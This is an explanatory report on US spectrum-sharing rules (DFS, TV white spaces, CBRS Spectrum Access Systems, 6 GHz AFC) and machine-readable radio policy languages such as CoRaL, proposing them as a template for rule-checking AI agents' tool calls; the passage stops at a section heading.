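# Machine-Readable, Certifiable Policies for Autonomous Agents: Spectrum Sharing as a Template for AI

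## How radios came to share bands under machine-checked rules

Spectrum sharing means that several independent groups use one band of radio frequencies, usually an older group with prior rights and newcomers who must avoid interfering with it. Since 2003, the US Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates radio use outside the federal government, has written rules for several bands that let devices pick their own channel. The devices must stay within limits that software can check, and in most of these bands they also need permission from a database. A related problem now arises with AI agents, which are systems built on a language model that act through software tools with little or no human approval of each step. Many agents act at once on websites, code repositories and computing systems that other people also depend on. Spectrum sharing offers more than twenty years of experience,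 including failures, with automated devices in a comparable position.

### Interference and who has to put up with it

A radio receiver picks up whatever energy arrives on its channel, so a transmitter can disrupt reception for strangers. The US Navy reported this effect in December 1899, after its officers had watched the Marconi wireless telegraph in use during the America's Cup yacht races. When a third station within range began to signal, messages between the first two became "confused and unintelligible". Tenhula and Frank (2025), in *The Untold History of “Harmful Interference”*, quote that report and 1908 Senate testimony in which a rear admiral called wireless telegraphy "simply chaos" because the stronger station overcame the weaker.

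The operator of a receiver that suffers interference often cannot tell who is responsible, because the unwanted energy shows up only as noise or missing data. When the Federal Aviation Administration reported in early 2009 that something was disturbing its airport weather radars, government engineers had to do field studies to find the source. They traced it to wireless internet equipment from more than one manufacturer. *Lessons Learned from the Development and Deployment of 5 GHz Unlicensed National Information Infrastructure* (Sanders, Drocella and colleagues, 2019) describes the investigation from inside the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), which manages the federal government's frequencies. Interference may also have no single source, since many weak signals can add up to a damaging one.

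Regulators first kept users apart by dividing the spectrum into bands, assigning each band to a type of service such as broadcasting or radar, and limiting power and antennas. Where two services had to share a band, regulators ranked them. *Finding the Harm in Harmful Interference* (CommLawBlog, 2009) describes the ranking. Primary users come first, and those of equal rank may not cause harmful interference to each other. Secondary users may not cause it to primary users and must accept it from them. Unlicensed users may not cause it to either group and must accept it from everyone. In this report, an incumbent is a user with prior rights in a band whom newcomers must protect from interference.

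A licence gives a named holder the right to transmit on stated frequencies. Unlicensed use needs no such permission, so anyone may buy a Wi-Fi router and switch it on. But the owner has no claim to a clear channel and, if the router causes harmful interference, must correct the fault at once or shut it down. The FCC's *Unlicensed Use of the 6 GHz Band* (2026) restates that the same condition applies to the newest devices.

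The rules then depend on what "harmful" means. International regulators first defined harmful interference in 1947, and US regulators use nearly the same wording as the current international text. The definition covers interference that endangers the functioning of navigation and other safety services, or that "seriously degrades, obstructs, or repeatedly interrupts" any other service operating within the rules. Tenhula and Frank collect decades of complaints that this definition is vague. The FCC's technical advisers wrote in 2014 that deciding whether interference is harmful is "technically complex and highly subjective". Defenders answer that a flexible definition lets regulators judge case by case.

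That defence does not help software, which needs a number. For everyday purposes, each sharing regime therefore replaces the legal standard with measurable limits. For example, the US rules for the 3.5 GHz band protect certain satellite ground stations by capping the combined power that reaches them from all newcomers on the same channel within 150 kilometres. A computer can check a proposed transmission against the cap, which is −129 dBm per megahertz, or roughly 10⁻¹⁶ watts. Meeting the cap does not settle whether a signal causes harm, and the legal duty not to cause harm stays in force.

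### What a radio can settle for itself

Licences covered nearly all the useful frequencies, but measurements by an FCC task force in 2002 found that much of the prized spectrum was idle at any given time and place. This mismatch created pressure to share. Zhao and Sadler, in *Dynamic Spectrum Access*, attribute the idle spectrum to exclusive licensing, because a licence holder who transmits in bursts leaves gaps that nobody else may use.

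Technology for using the gaps was already being developed. In a software-defined radio, software rather than fixed circuitry sets the frequency, power and type of signal. A cognitive radio also reconfigures itself in response to what it detects around it, adjusting where in the band it transmits, when and how strongly. Newcomers can share a band with an incumbent by transmitting so faintly that the signal disappears into background noise, or by using the times and places that the incumbent leaves empty. The second approach permits much more power but is riskier, because the radio must correctly determine that the channel is empty.

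It cannot simply look. What needs protection is a receiver, and a receiver emits almost nothing. A television set is silent on the air whether or not anyone is watching. The usual substitute is to search for the incumbent's transmitter and leave a margin, and Zhao and Sadler give the arithmetic. Suppose a newcomer's detector can find any incumbent transmitter within distance $d$, and that it finds none. The nearest one is then further off than $d$. Its receivers lie within its range $R_p$, so no receiver can be closer to the newcomer than $d - R_p$. If signals weaken with distance raised to the power $\alpha$, and $\eta$ is the strongest interference a receiver may suffer, the newcomer's power $P$ must satisfy

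$$P \le \eta\,(d - R_p)^{\alpha}$$

A detector that reaches only as far as the incumbent's own signal, with $d = R_p$, therefore permits no transmit power. A longer reach permits more, and with $\alpha = 2$, doubling the margin permits four times the power. The formula leaves out hills, walls and the combined effect of several newcomers. It is also wasteful, because the radio must stay off the air even when all the incumbent's listeners are on the far side of the incumbent's transmitter. Detectors also make mistakes, and Zhao and Sadler point out that a regulator has to accept some small probability of collision, because a limit of zero would prevent any newcomer from ever transmitting.

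If the regulator knows where the incumbents are, a device can report its position to a database and get back a list of usable channels, without having to detect the incumbents itself. This works well when the incumbents are TV stations, which stay put, but badly when they are radars on moving ships.

### Four American regimes

The FCC has tried both methods and mixtures of them. In 1997 it opened parts of the 5 GHz band to unlicensed devices with power limits, but declined NTIA's recommendation that the devices also monitor their channel. By 2003 manufacturers wanted to use the equipment outdoors, sell the same models worldwide, and operate on additional frequencies that radars already occupied. On 18 November 2003 the FCC required dynamic frequency selection (DFS), under which a device listens for radar and leaves the channel when it detects one. According to Sanders and colleagues, DFS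 took about a decade to develop and required no changes to the radars.

The television bands came next. In 2004 the FCC proposed letting unlicensed devices use "white spaces", the TV channels that no station uses in a given area. According to its summary of the proceeding in the Federal Register (2009), a coalition that included Google, Intel and Microsoft wanted portable devices to rely on sensing alone. Broadcasters argued that sensing was inadequate without a database, and makers of wireless microphones worried about protecting a service that moves from venue to venue. Laboratory tests in 2007 gave the sceptics some support. Of the two prototypes that proponents had submitted, one generally detected TV signals at the claimed level but did poorly with wireless microphones. The other could not reliably detect either, and its builder later found that the sensing function had been faulty.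 Two prototypes are thin evidence for judging the technology as a whole.

In November 2008 the FCC approved white space devices and required them both to use a database and to sense TV signals and microphones. TV Technology's *Special Report* on the rules describes the sensing requirement. The FCC dropped that requirement in September 2010 for devices that use a database, as Sports Video Group reported in *FCC Frees Up Vacant TV Airwaves for "Super Wi-Fi" Technologies* (2010). Private companies run the databases. A device gets from them a list of the channels free at its location and the maximum power on each, as set out in the FCC's *Amendment of Part 15 of the Commission’s Rules for Unlicensed Operations* (2022).

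Some of the incumbents at 3.5 GHz are military radars whose use of the band changes, so a list of fixed locations would not be enough. The rules, in the Code of Federal Regulations' *Citizens Broadband Radio Service* (2015), use dedicated sensors outside the devices to detect federal signals and report them to a Spectrum Access System (SAS), which authorizes every base station in the band. Within 300 seconds of such a report, the SAS must confirm that the affected stations have stopped or moved to another frequency. The rules divide newcomers into two ranks. Priority licensees hold 10-megahertz channels county by county, and general users may use the remaining spectrum with no right to protection from interference.

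The 6 GHz band is the most recent of the four. In April 2020 the FCC allowed standard-power Wi-Fi access points in the band, with channels and power assigned by a service called Automated Frequency Coordination (AFC). These access points may operate outdoors at power levels similar to those at 5 GHz (Federal Register, 2020). The main incumbents are fixed microwave links, which are used to coordinate trains, control pipelines and help manage electric grids. FCC records from August 2025 list about 48,000 call signs for these links in the two parts of the band that AFC covers.

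| Regime | First US rules | Main users protected | How the device finds a free channel |
|---|---|---|---|
| DFS, 5 GHz | 2003 | Weather, military and other federal radars | Senses |
| White space databases, TV channels | 2008 | TV stations, wireless microphones | Queries a database; until 2010 it also had to sense |
| SAS, 3.5 GHz | 2015 | Federal radars, satellite ground stations, earlier broadband licensees | Queries a database, which separate sensors inform |
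| AFC, 6 GHz | 2020 | Fixed microwave links | Queries a database |

These arrangements could still change. In January 2026 the FCC added a class of 6 GHz devices that download a map of forbidden zones and keep out of them. At 3.5 GHz, Google will stop running its SAS in June 2027, and *CBRS Users Should Plan Early for a Spectrum Manager Switch, Federated Says* (Neenan, 2026) reports Federated's advice that customers arrange a replacement early. Supporters of the band also fear that the FCC will raise power levels or auction frequencies, according to *Citizens Broadband Radio Users Depend on Free Tier, New America Says* (Neenan, 2026).

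### The working parts

These regimes have five main parts, though not every regime has fully developed all of them. One is a rule language, which expresses a regulator's limits in a form the software can use. For DFS, this is just a short list of thresholds and time limits that the manufacturer programs in. Researchers, some of them in the XG program of the US military's research agency DARPA, had the more ambitious idea of machine-readable policies, which are rules in a formal language that engineers can replace without rebuilding the radio. A policy engine, called a policy reasoner in the radio literature, checks each proposed transmission against these policies. In one design that Zhao and Sadler describe, the engine can allow the transmission, block it, or allow it with constraints, such as a lower power limit.

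A database service issues a grant, a time-limited permission to transmit on stated frequencies at a stated maximum power. A device should fail closed, meaning it stops transmitting when it has no valid grant or cannot check the one it has. The service's decision is only as good as its input data, especially the device's location and the records of who needs protection from interference.

Regulators certify a device before sale if it passes tests against published requirements. The group that designed the DFS tests chose to examine how devices behave when a radar signal appears, so that regulators would not have to review what Sanders and colleagues call "literally millions of lines of programming code". Penalties address violations that the tests do not prevent, and have been necessary because some operators altered certified 5 GHz equipment so that it no longer responded to radar.

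### AI agents and the comparison with spectrum

An AI agent acts through tool calls, which are single requests to run a piece of software, such as sending a message or changing a file. Like a radio transmission, a tool call can affect infrastructure that many independent parties share and can spoil for one another. A policy engine could in principle sit between the agent and the tool, as it does between a radio's software and its antenna. AI agents on shared systems might be held to rules in the same way, with limits that software checks before each action, permissions that expire, certified products and penalties for tampering. It is not obvious that this would work, because a tool call may contain any text or code, while a proposed transmission comes down to a handful of numbers.

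Most writers who have compared AI regulation with the FCC's work were asking what sort of agency or licence AI companies should face, not how machines could check the rules. PeaceVoice's *Why we need a Federal Artificial Intelligence Commission* describes how the FCC licensed broadcasters and held them to a public-interest standard, and treats that as a precedent for a federal AI regulator. Brookings' *Governing the AI transition* draws its lessons from the Telecommunications Act of 1996, which was mainly about competition. Jessica Rosenworcel, a former FCC chair, instead discussed using AI in radios. In remarks quoted in TV Technology's *FCC Launches Technical Inquiry Into Using AI and Other Tools*, Rosenworcel suggested that radios equipped with AI might avoid interfering with one another "without a central authority".

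Tom Wheeler, who chaired the FCC from 2013 to 2017, gives the fullest comparison of spectrum licensing with AI licensing. In 2023 Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, asked Congress for an agency to license AI development above a certain scale of capability. Wheeler replied in Brookings' *Licensing AI is not the answer* (2024). He argues that a licence primarily excludes others, and that spectrum licensing was a "blunt instrument" that protected the holders' business better than it governed their conduct. Broadcasters got many of their public obligations weakened or removed. Wheeler adds that licensing suits AI even less, because open-source models are free to download and, unlike the airwaves, not scarce. The parallel is pirate radio. One station that the FCC closed in Wheeler's time consisted of a laptop and an off-the-shelf transmitter in a Brooklyn attic, and the agency sends out vehicles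 with direction-finding equipment to locate others.

These are a former regulator's recollections, not a study, but the pirate example is a real difficulty for any scheme that relies on approved products. The point about scarcity is weaker for agents. Models can be copied without limit, but agents use up a website's capacity and a repository maintainer's time, which are limited.

Wheeler did want to keep the radio system's standards for devices. The battery-powered Tickle Me Elmo doll, for example, emitted a faint radio signal and so had to meet FCC criteria. Those criteria limited the doll's effects on other spectrum users but left its design to the manufacturer. Wheeler proposed similar standards for all AI providers and a new agency to oversee and enforce them. The article does not mention the 3.5 GHz rules, which the FCC issued in 2015 while Wheeler was chairman. Under those rules, a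 device needs both a certificate and permission before it transmits.

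## Writing spectrum rules in a language radios can evaluate

The US military made the most ambitious attempt to write spectrum rules for machines. Units going abroad had to request frequencies long in advance, and spectrum managers checked the requests against other uses, system by system and country by country. DARPA's neXt Generation Communications (XG) program set out to build radios that would find idle frequencies themselves. Such a radio might cover thousands of megahertz and move between countries whose rules differ and change. Ramanathan and Partridge (2005) argue in *Next Generation (XG) Architecture and Protocol Development (XAP)* that manufacturers could not practically program a separate set of rules for every combination of band, place and mode of operation.

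The contractor BBN Technologies developed XG's first policy language in 2003 and 2004. SRI International, a non-profit research institute, then designed a replacement called CoRaL (Cognitive Radio Language). In both designs, the radio loads its policies from a memory card or over the internet. The designers expected that keeping the rules separate from the radio would simplify approval, because regulators could certify the policy engine and each policy once, apart from any particular radio. They also hoped to end a standoff in which regulators waited for the technology before drafting rules and manufacturers waited for the rules before building it.

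### What a CoRaL policy contains

CoRaL is a restricted form of typed first-order logic. First-order logic is a formal language for statements about objects and their properties, including statements that some or all objects meet a condition. "Typed" means each object belongs to a declared kind, such as a frequency or a transmission, and each operation applies only to certain kinds. Wilkins, Denker and colleagues (2007), in *Policy-Based Cognitive Radios*, give the example of a function that takes a transmission and returns its centre frequency.

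The radio and the engine need a common vocabulary, which CoRaL keeps in files called ontologies. SRI supplied ontologies for power, time, signals, radio capabilities and other basics, and policy authors can add their own. For a demonstration at a 2007 conference in Dublin, Denker, Elenius and colleagues (2007), in *Demonstration of a Policy Engine for Spectrum Sharing*, added one that defines types of antenna and another that gives the coordinates of the city centre and Trinity College. An ontology only defines terms. Permissions and prohibitions belong in policies, each of which must contain at least one rule that begins "allow if" or "disallow if". A rule for part of the 5 GHz band reads:

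`allow if centerFrequency(req_transmission) in {5180.0 .. 5250.0};`

`req_transmission` stands for the transmission the radio has proposed. Other rules can depend on the time of day or the radio's location, owner, technical capabilities or detected signals. One of SRI's "disallow" rules prohibits transmission in a list of aeronautical navigation bands, including 2700 to 2900 MHz, in all four of the demonstration's operating phases, which ranged from day-to-day work to natural disasters.

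CoRaL also has a notation for power masks. A transmitter always leaks some energy outside its channel, and a power mask is a curve that limits the leakage at each distance from the channel's centre. Regulators publish these curves as graphs or tables, and CoRaL stores each one as a list of points joined by straight lines or steps. The European mask for 5 GHz devices, which SRI encoded, requires no reduction in power within 9 MHz of the centre, then a fall to a hundredth at 11 MHz and a ten-thousandth at 30 MHz. A built-in function compares the mask with the curve that describes the radio.

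### A request and its possible replies

In SRI's architecture, a strategy component controls the radio's transmissions. It reads the sensors, picks a frequency and power, and sends the policy engine a request with three parts: a description of the radio, a description of the proposed transmission, and evidence such as a location or a signal measurement. The engine can return "yes", "no", or "yes, if these constraints are met". The radio may transmit only after a plain yes. If the engine cannot establish permission in time, the radio may not transmit.

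The listen-before-talk rule is a simple case. In English, it allows a transmission if the strongest signal the radio has sensed is at most −80 dBm and the radio's own power is at most 10 milliwatts. The unit dBm counts decibels relative to one milliwatt, so −80 dBm is a hundred-millionth of a milliwatt. In logical notation, with $e$ for a piece of signal evidence in the request, the rule is

$$\text{allow if}\quad \exists e:\; P_{\text{sensed}}(e) \le -80\ \text{dBm}\;\;\text{and}\;\; P_{\text{transmit}} \le 10\ \text{mW}$$

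Suppose this is the only active policy and a radio proposes to transmit at 5500 MHz with 10 milliwatts. If its request includes a measurement of −85 dBm, both conditions hold and the engine returns yes. If the measurement is −70 dBm, the engine returns no, and the strategy component can try another frequency or listen again later.

If the request includes the −85 dBm measurement but omits the transmit power, the engine returns the missing condition, a power of at most 10 milliwatts, and the strategy component can resubmit the request with a suitable value. If the request instead lacks a measurement, the engine returns the condition that sensed power be at most −80 dBm, and the radio has to listen before it resubmits the request. This third kind of reply lets a radio put off resource-intensive sensing until the engine reports that a policy requires it. A simpler radio can ignore the returned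 constraints and try frequencies from a table until one is approved.

Wilkins and colleagues report that SRI's first engine returned only yes or no, not the third reply, and that a more capable version was under development. The abstract of Denker, Elenius and colleagues' *CoRaL* (2007) lists deriving missing requirements among the engine's functions. *Towards Collaborative and Dynamic Spectrum Sharing via Interpretation of Spectrum Access Policies* (2021) reviewed two implementations of CoRaL. The first did not find such opportunities, and the second, as far as the reviewers knew, had never become a standalone system.

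Field experience with CoRaL is also limited. In August 2006, XG radios at Fort A.P. Hill in Virginia detected conventional radios and changed channel quickly enough not to affect them. But Denker and colleagues explain that the XG radios ran a simpler engine from Shared Spectrum Company, which used a less expressive language. SRI's engine processed recorded sensor data at the same event. The test is therefore stronger evidence for policy-controlled radios in general than for CoRaL.

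### Why the engine keeps no history

The engine stores the active policies but no record of earlier requests or measurements. Wilkins and colleagues made it stateless so that authorities could verify it. An engine with a memory might have an unlimited number of possible states, and its decisions would depend on the quality and timing of each update. A stateless engine gives the same reply to the same request under the same policies, except when a time-out occurs, so a tester can examine requests one at a time.

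The drawback is that the radio must supply every fact about the past. Denker and colleagues mention rules that permit a transmission if no signal above a given level has appeared for a given number of seconds. Another component has to store the detections and include them in the request, and the engine accepts them without verifying them. Similarly, CoRaL's vocabulary includes a maximum time on the air and a minimum pause afterwards. The engine can check the values in a proposal, but it cannot verify whether the radio paused long enough after its previous transmission.

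Limits on a total are even harder. A stateless engine inside one radio has no record of other transmitters, so it could not apply the 3.5 GHz cap on combined power at satellite ground stations. The SAS can apply the cap because it authorizes all the base stations that contribute to the total.

### Formal rules that misstate their intent

The listen-before-talk rule also shows how a formal rule can differ from what its author meant. The May 2006 draft of the CoRaL article (Wilkins, Denker and colleagues, 2006) gives the sensing threshold as `-80.0E-2`, which is −0.8 because E-2 means "divide by 100". If the unit is dBm, a radio could transmit over signals about 80 million times stronger than the English rule permits. This is plainly an error, since the explanation below the rule still gives −80 dBm. It may have come from a unit conversion, because the draft's power limit, `10.0E-3`, is correct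 if the unit is watts, but decibel values can't be converted by multiplying.

The April 2007 manuscript, dated four months before *IEEE Wireless Communications* published the paper by Wilkins and colleagues, has the correct threshold of −80. But its power limit now reads 100, while the English version still says 10 milliwatts. The new limit is ten times too high if the unit is milliwatts and 10,000 times too high if it is watts. In dBm, it would be ten million watts. CoRaL at the time gave each kind of quantity one built-in unit and did not let policy writers specify another, so the rule does not show which unit applies. Type checking cannot catch the mistake either, because 100 is a valid power.

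These are printed examples, and nothing suggests that a radio ever transmitted under them. But several other examples have subtler mismatches:

- The 5180 to 5250 MHz rule checks only the centre frequency. A signal 20 MHz wide and centred on 5250 MHz would pass, although half of it lies above the band.
- One rule in Denker and colleagues should, according to its English description, apply during a special event and only in a certain region. The formal version joins the two conditions with "or", so either is enough.
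- The conditions for the Dublin conference frequencies called for omnidirectional antennas. The formal rules check the antenna's height and polarisation but leave that requirement out.

Even with the right numbers, an engine that correctly applies the printed listen-before-talk rule will approve a radio that listened on the wrong channel. The rule requires at least one measurement to be quiet enough, but it does not require that measurement to come from the channel the radio would use. A fuller policy could add that condition.

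Tools can help, such as the authoring software from Shared Spectrum Company that Foster, McHenry and colleagues describe in *Cognitive Radio Access Management for Public Safety Communications Systems* (2009). Its forms check the syntax and type of each entry, which would not have caught −0.8. Its simulator is more likely to catch such an error, because a policy author can load a policy onto a virtual radio, move it around a map and see green or red according to whether it would transmit. The company described the whole system as a proof of concept that still needed live field demonstrations.

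### Expressiveness against speed

Rules written in a more expressive language generally take longer to evaluate. Some logics, such as full first-order logic, are so expressive that no program is guaranteed to answer every question, however fast the computer. Logicians call these logics undecidable. CoRaL therefore limits statements about "some" or "every" object mainly to finite collections, such as the antennas on a radio. SRI also wanted policy authors to be able to predict the engine's answer and how long it would take. SRI's engine first discards policies that cannot apply to a request, then simplifies the remaining conditions step by step, which avoids an exhaustive search.

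XG required radios to be able to leave a channel within 50 milliseconds, and Wilkins and colleagues used that as the engine's deadline. They loaded more than 50 policies and generated about 2,500 requests, one for each megahertz that the sensor covered. A standard laptop processed around 200 requests a second, or one every 5 milliseconds. That average is well under the limit, but the slowest request must also meet it. The test also used the engine that returned only yes or no, and working out which constraints would make an incomplete request acceptable is harder.

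The survey *Towards Collaborative and Dynamic Spectrum Sharing* covers systems at other points on the same scale. The BRESAP engine turns policies into decision diagrams, which are networks of true-or-false tests. This simplifies computation but excludes any rule that cannot be reduced to a finite set of such tests. At the other end, one team used Athena, a theorem-proving environment that handles first-order logic with arithmetic. Their system could suggest alternatives after a refusal, but the survey describes it as a tool for experiments, not a standalone policy engine. Rule languages for AI agents involve the same trade-off between what rules can express and how easily they can be evaluated.

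### How the other languages compare

The table compares CoRaL with three other systems. The response times come from different computers and tasks, so they can't be used to rank the languages.

| System | Rules it can state | Main gaps | Reported response time |
|---|---|---|---|
| BBN's XG language, 2005 | Limits by frequency, place, time, device and sensed signal; formulas; precedence | Could state but not check alternative groups of rules; no delegation of authority | 55 ms with 28 policies; 234 ms with 86 |
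| CoRaL, 2007 | Similar limits, power masks, concepts that authors define | No choice of units; no stored history | 5 ms on average with over 50 policies |
| Dynamic Spectrum Access Policy Framework, 2020 | Limits by device, frequency, place and time; precedence | Holds obligations as text; cannot yet handle places described relative to others | Under 10 s |
| 2021 policy interpreter | Ranges of frequency, time, place and power; logical conditions | Treats areas as rectangles when it looks for alternatives | None reported |

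BBN built its language on OWL, the Web Ontology Language, a web standard for describing categories and their relationships. Each rule has three parts, which select the situations it covers, define an opportunity, and limit how the radio may use that opportunity. A radio must meet the limits in all the rules that apply, unless a rule about precedence intervenes. A regulator could cap power across the television band and later add a bandwidth limit for channels 58 to 63 without rewriting the first rule. Ramanathan and Partridge preferred this to a long chain of if-then-else instructions, in which a small policy change might require edits in many places.

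Some of BBN's test policies went beyond fixed thresholds. One for television channels tied the permitted power to the strength of the TV signal that the radio had sensed. With $S$ for the transmitted power in dBm per hertz and $P_{\text{sensed}}$ for the sensed power in dBm, it required

$$S \le \min(-160 - P_{\text{sensed}},\; -40), \qquad P_{\text{sensed}} < -107$$

A radio that sensed a TV signal at −110 could transmit at −50. If the signal was ten times weaker, at −120, the radio could transmit ten times more strongly, at the maximum of −40.

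The OWL design was slow, however. BBN's times in the table cover only checking a request after the engine has prepared the policies. The prototype repeated that preparation for every request, which took another 4.95 seconds with 86 policies. Much of the work came from precedence, because 21 statements about which rules override others expanded into 916. BBN expected large savings from storing the prepared policies. But even without preparation, both checking times, measured on a laptop that was modest for 2005, exceed the 50-millisecond limit SRI later set.

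BBN also tried searching for permitted transmissions. In one test, the policies allowed transmission from 1433 to 1445 MHz, except between 1442 and 1443. A general query produced 1,024 candidate regions, many of little use to a radio. When the query specified that the radio needed 9 MHz, the search found the only range that fits. A useful "yes, if" reply therefore depends on the radio's needs as well as the regulator's rules.

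After XG, the IEEE, an engineering association that publishes technical standards, set out requirements for policy languages in standard 1900.5 (2011) and defined a language in 1900.5.1 (2020). IEEE says the language is meant to let users define policies unambiguously, through strict use of first-order logic, and exchange them without changing their meaning. The standard defines each statement by what must be true before and after it runs, and IEEE lists a reference interpreter or compiler among its contents. It also covers the compatibility limits of a companion standard, 1900.5.2. Evaluation speed depends on the software that implements the language. A shared definition prevents two engines from interpreting the same rule differently, but an author could still enter a wrong value such as −0.8.

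*A Semantic Framework for Enabling Radio Spectrum Policy Management and Evaluation* (Santos, Mulvehill and colleagues, 2020) describes the Dynamic Spectrum Access Policy Framework, which returned to OWL, this time to help human spectrum managers handle requests for many radios at once in settings such as military exercises. The framework contained about 165 policies from NTIA's manual for federal frequencies. One of these lets a certain family of military radios use 1755 to 1780 MHz at six named bases. The framework permits a request from Yuma Proving Ground and refuses one from a location the policy doesn't cover, explaining that the location is not permitted. A manager can add a local rule that closes the band for an afternoon and give it higher precedence. The framework did not yet prevent two conflicting rules from having equal precedence.

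The 2020 framework can also permit a request subject to obligations. A constraint in CoRaL's third reply is a formula, so the engine can check whether a revised request satisfies it, but the 2020 framework stores an obligation as text or a standard label. For example, commercial users of the 1755 MHz band must first have "successfully coordinated on a nationwide basis". No measurement or coordinate in a request can establish that, so a person or another system has to check. To meet its ten-second requirement, the team divided the requests into groups and processed them in parallel. Ten seconds may be fast enough for planning an exercise, but it is far too long for a radio that has just detected an incumbent.

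The 2021 system again interprets policies inside the radio, and is designed on the assumption that rules will change after deployment. It distinguishes two kinds of policy. The first is a box, meaning a range for each of several quantities such as frequency, time, location and power. The second is a logical condition that no single box can represent. For instance, a rule might allow one type of signal 2 kilometres from a protected station but require another type to stay 3 kilometres away and meet a different power limit.

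Boxes make it easier to suggest alternatives after a refusal. The software takes the boxes in which transmission is allowed, keeps the parts that overlap the radio's request, and cuts out any forbidden boxes, leaving a list of permitted options. The radio then doesn't have to send request after request until one passes. *Towards Collaborative and Dynamic Spectrum Sharing* also simulates radios that cannot interpret logical conditions. As the share of policies with such conditions rises to 100 percent, the rate at which the radios avoid interference falls to one half. That endpoint follows from an assumption that a misread policy causes interference at random half the time, which the team calls "somewhat arbitrary". The simulation is therefore weak evidence of how much logical rules matter in practice.

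### What regulators adopted instead

None of the four American regimes requires a radio to load rules in a formal policy language, and none of the projects above reports a regulator elsewhere that does. Ramanathan and Partridge expected officials to keep writing policy in English at first, with someone else encoding it afterwards. Santos and colleagues still worked this way in 2020, when a domain expert wrote out by hand the logic of each rule in English documents from NTIA and the FCC. One of many proposals for formal rules came from Ginsberg, Horne and Poston at MITRE, a non-profit research organisation, who suggested in *Cognitive Radio, Spectrum Policy Specification, and the Semantic Web* that DFS itself be expressed in a standard format for exchanging rules. Manufacturers still implemented DFS in their own software, and in the other three regimes the database operators turn the FCC's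 ordinary regulations into code.

There are probably several practical reasons for this. XG was meant for radios that might roam over most of the spectrum and cross borders, which would subject them to an unmanageable number of rule sets. A Wi-Fi access point works in a few bands under one country's rules, which the manufacturer can program in. When a limit changes, updating a few databases is also simpler than sending a new policy to every device. And a database operator can combine records from many users, as the 3.5 GHz power cap requires.

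A device needs a connection to the central service, a requirement XG was meant to avoid. A military radio in the field may not have that connection. The map-based 6 GHz devices of January 2026 come closer to the XG idea because they apply the forbidden zones themselves. But the map is only data for a rule already built into the device, so it cannot introduce a new kind of condition as a CoRaL policy could.

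## Getting permission to transmit from a database

A base station in the US 3.5 GHz band, the Citizens Broadband Radio Service (CBRS), sends its details to a Spectrum Access System (SAS), which applies the rules and returns a short-lived permission to transmit, so the base station does not have to interpret spectrum policy. Part 96 of the Code of Federal Regulations sets the duties and deadlines for both. The Wireless Innovation Forum (2017), an industry body, pointed out that Part 96 lacks the detail that equipment from different companies needs to work together. The Forum wrote standards to fill the gap, including *Signaling Protocols and Procedures for Citizens Broadband Radio Service (CBRS)* (2016), which defines the messages between the base station and the SAS.

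### From registration to the first transmission

The station starts every exchange with the SAS. It authenticates itself over an encrypted connection, then registers by sending its location, antenna height, power class, serial number, FCC identification number and other details. It generally has 60 seconds to report a change in any of them. For most stations, a certified installer has to vouch for the data. The SAS checks the identification number against the FCC's list of certified equipment, then returns either an ID for the station or an error message.

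In the next step, the spectrum inquiry, the station requests a list of the frequencies it could use. Google Cloud's *Citizens Broadband Radio Service Device overview*, written for customers of Google's SAS, defines "available" loosely, as any channel on which the SAS can authorize at least some transmission at that location.

The station then requests a grant for a particular frequency range and maximum power. In Google Cloud's *Validate CBSD interoperability with SAS*, a test procedure for equipment, the station begins transmitting only after it has a grant and the SAS has approved its first heartbeat. The station sends this short message at intervals to request permission to use the grant for a little longer. One station can hold several grants. RED Technologies' *CBRS by the Numbers* (2025) reports 423,016 stations and 1,264,983 grants on 30 September 2025, or about three grants per station.

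The SAS may need a few minutes to calculate how much interference a new grant would cause, and it suspends the grant in its heartbeat replies until it finishes. If the grant would cause too much interference, it stays suspended until a longer calculation overnight. The SAS then ends the grant and suggests a lower power, and the station can apply again at that power. The "yes, if" reply in CoRaL had the same purpose as this suggestion, but a radio would have received it at once.

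A station that no longer needs a grant relinquishes it, and a station that leaves the service altogether deregisters.

### Heartbeats and lost contact

Each heartbeat approval includes an expiry time. If that time passes without a new approval, the station must stop using the grant within 60 seconds, according to Nokia's *CBSD heartbeat parameters*. The station needs no order to stop, so it fails closed.

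The length of the permission follows from the 300-second deadline for clearing stations out of a radar's way. Since the station starts every exchange, the SAS has to wait for the next heartbeat before it can refuse permission, and if the station's internet connection has failed, no heartbeat will arrive. Google's SAS used to let permissions expire after four minutes. A station that lost contact just after an approval would then stop within

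$$240\ \text{s} + 60\ \text{s} = 300\ \text{s}$$

which is exactly the deadline. Phones and other user devices depend on the station in turn. They may transmit only while they can decode its authorization signal, and must obey its instructions within 10 seconds.

Under this arrangement, a five-minute internet failure stopped a station from transmitting even if it was far from any radar. In September 2023 NTIA (2023) notified the FCC that SAS operators could begin extending the time a disconnected station may keep transmitting from 300 seconds to 24 hours. The trade publication RCR Wireless reported that the extension covers stations outside the "neighborhoods" of the areas where radars may appear. Google chose six hours for stations outside the radar areas, suggested a heartbeat every 30 minutes, and told customers that a lost connection would no longer interrupt their service. The FCC made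 this change by public notice. The text of Part 96 in force in June 2026 lists no amendment after 2020, so readers cannot learn the current limit from the regulation alone.

### Three tiers and radars at sea

Priority licensees rank below incumbents and above general users. The FCC can issue up to seven priority licences per county, each for ten years, and one company may hold up to four. The SAS picks each licence's channel from the lower two-thirds of the band and may change it temporarily to protect an incumbent.

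General users can transmit across the whole band, including on priority channels that nobody is using nearby. If a priority licensee's station has no contact with the SAS for seven days, the SAS stops reserving spectrum around it, so unused licences do not block the band. According to NTIA, 71.4 percent of stations relied entirely on general access in July 2024, and most stations with priority grants also held general ones.

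Private companies operate the sensors that detect naval radars along the coast. To limit what the sensors could reveal, Part 96 bars both the sensor networks and the SAS from connecting to military databases and from storing more information about a radar's movements than they need to run the system.

When a sensor reports a signal, the SAS activates protection for a predefined zone called a dynamic protection area. While the zone is active, the SAS suspends every grant on the zone's "move list", so only some of the nearby stations have to stop transmitting. The SAS compiles this list every night by ranking the grants on each channel by the interference they would cause in the zone and selecting the strongest contributors. A station's status can therefore change overnight because a neighbour has started or stopped transmitting, even if its own settings have stayed the same.

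All new grants in the neighborhood of a zone go on the move list for their first day because no overnight calculation has yet included them. If a radar appears that day, the SAS suspends these grants, even for weak and distant stations. Google partly remedies this for customers who need to renew a grant. If a station relinquishes a grant and requests another the same day, within the same frequencies and at no higher power, Google's SAS treats the new grant as a continuation of the old one.

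Some information about federal use comes from scheduling portals rather than sensors. At military test ranges, federal users enter their planned operations in a portal (FCC, 2023). In September 2023, the FCC announced a temporary portal for Hawaii so that commercial service could begin there before any sensors were in place.

### Why somebody has to add up the interference

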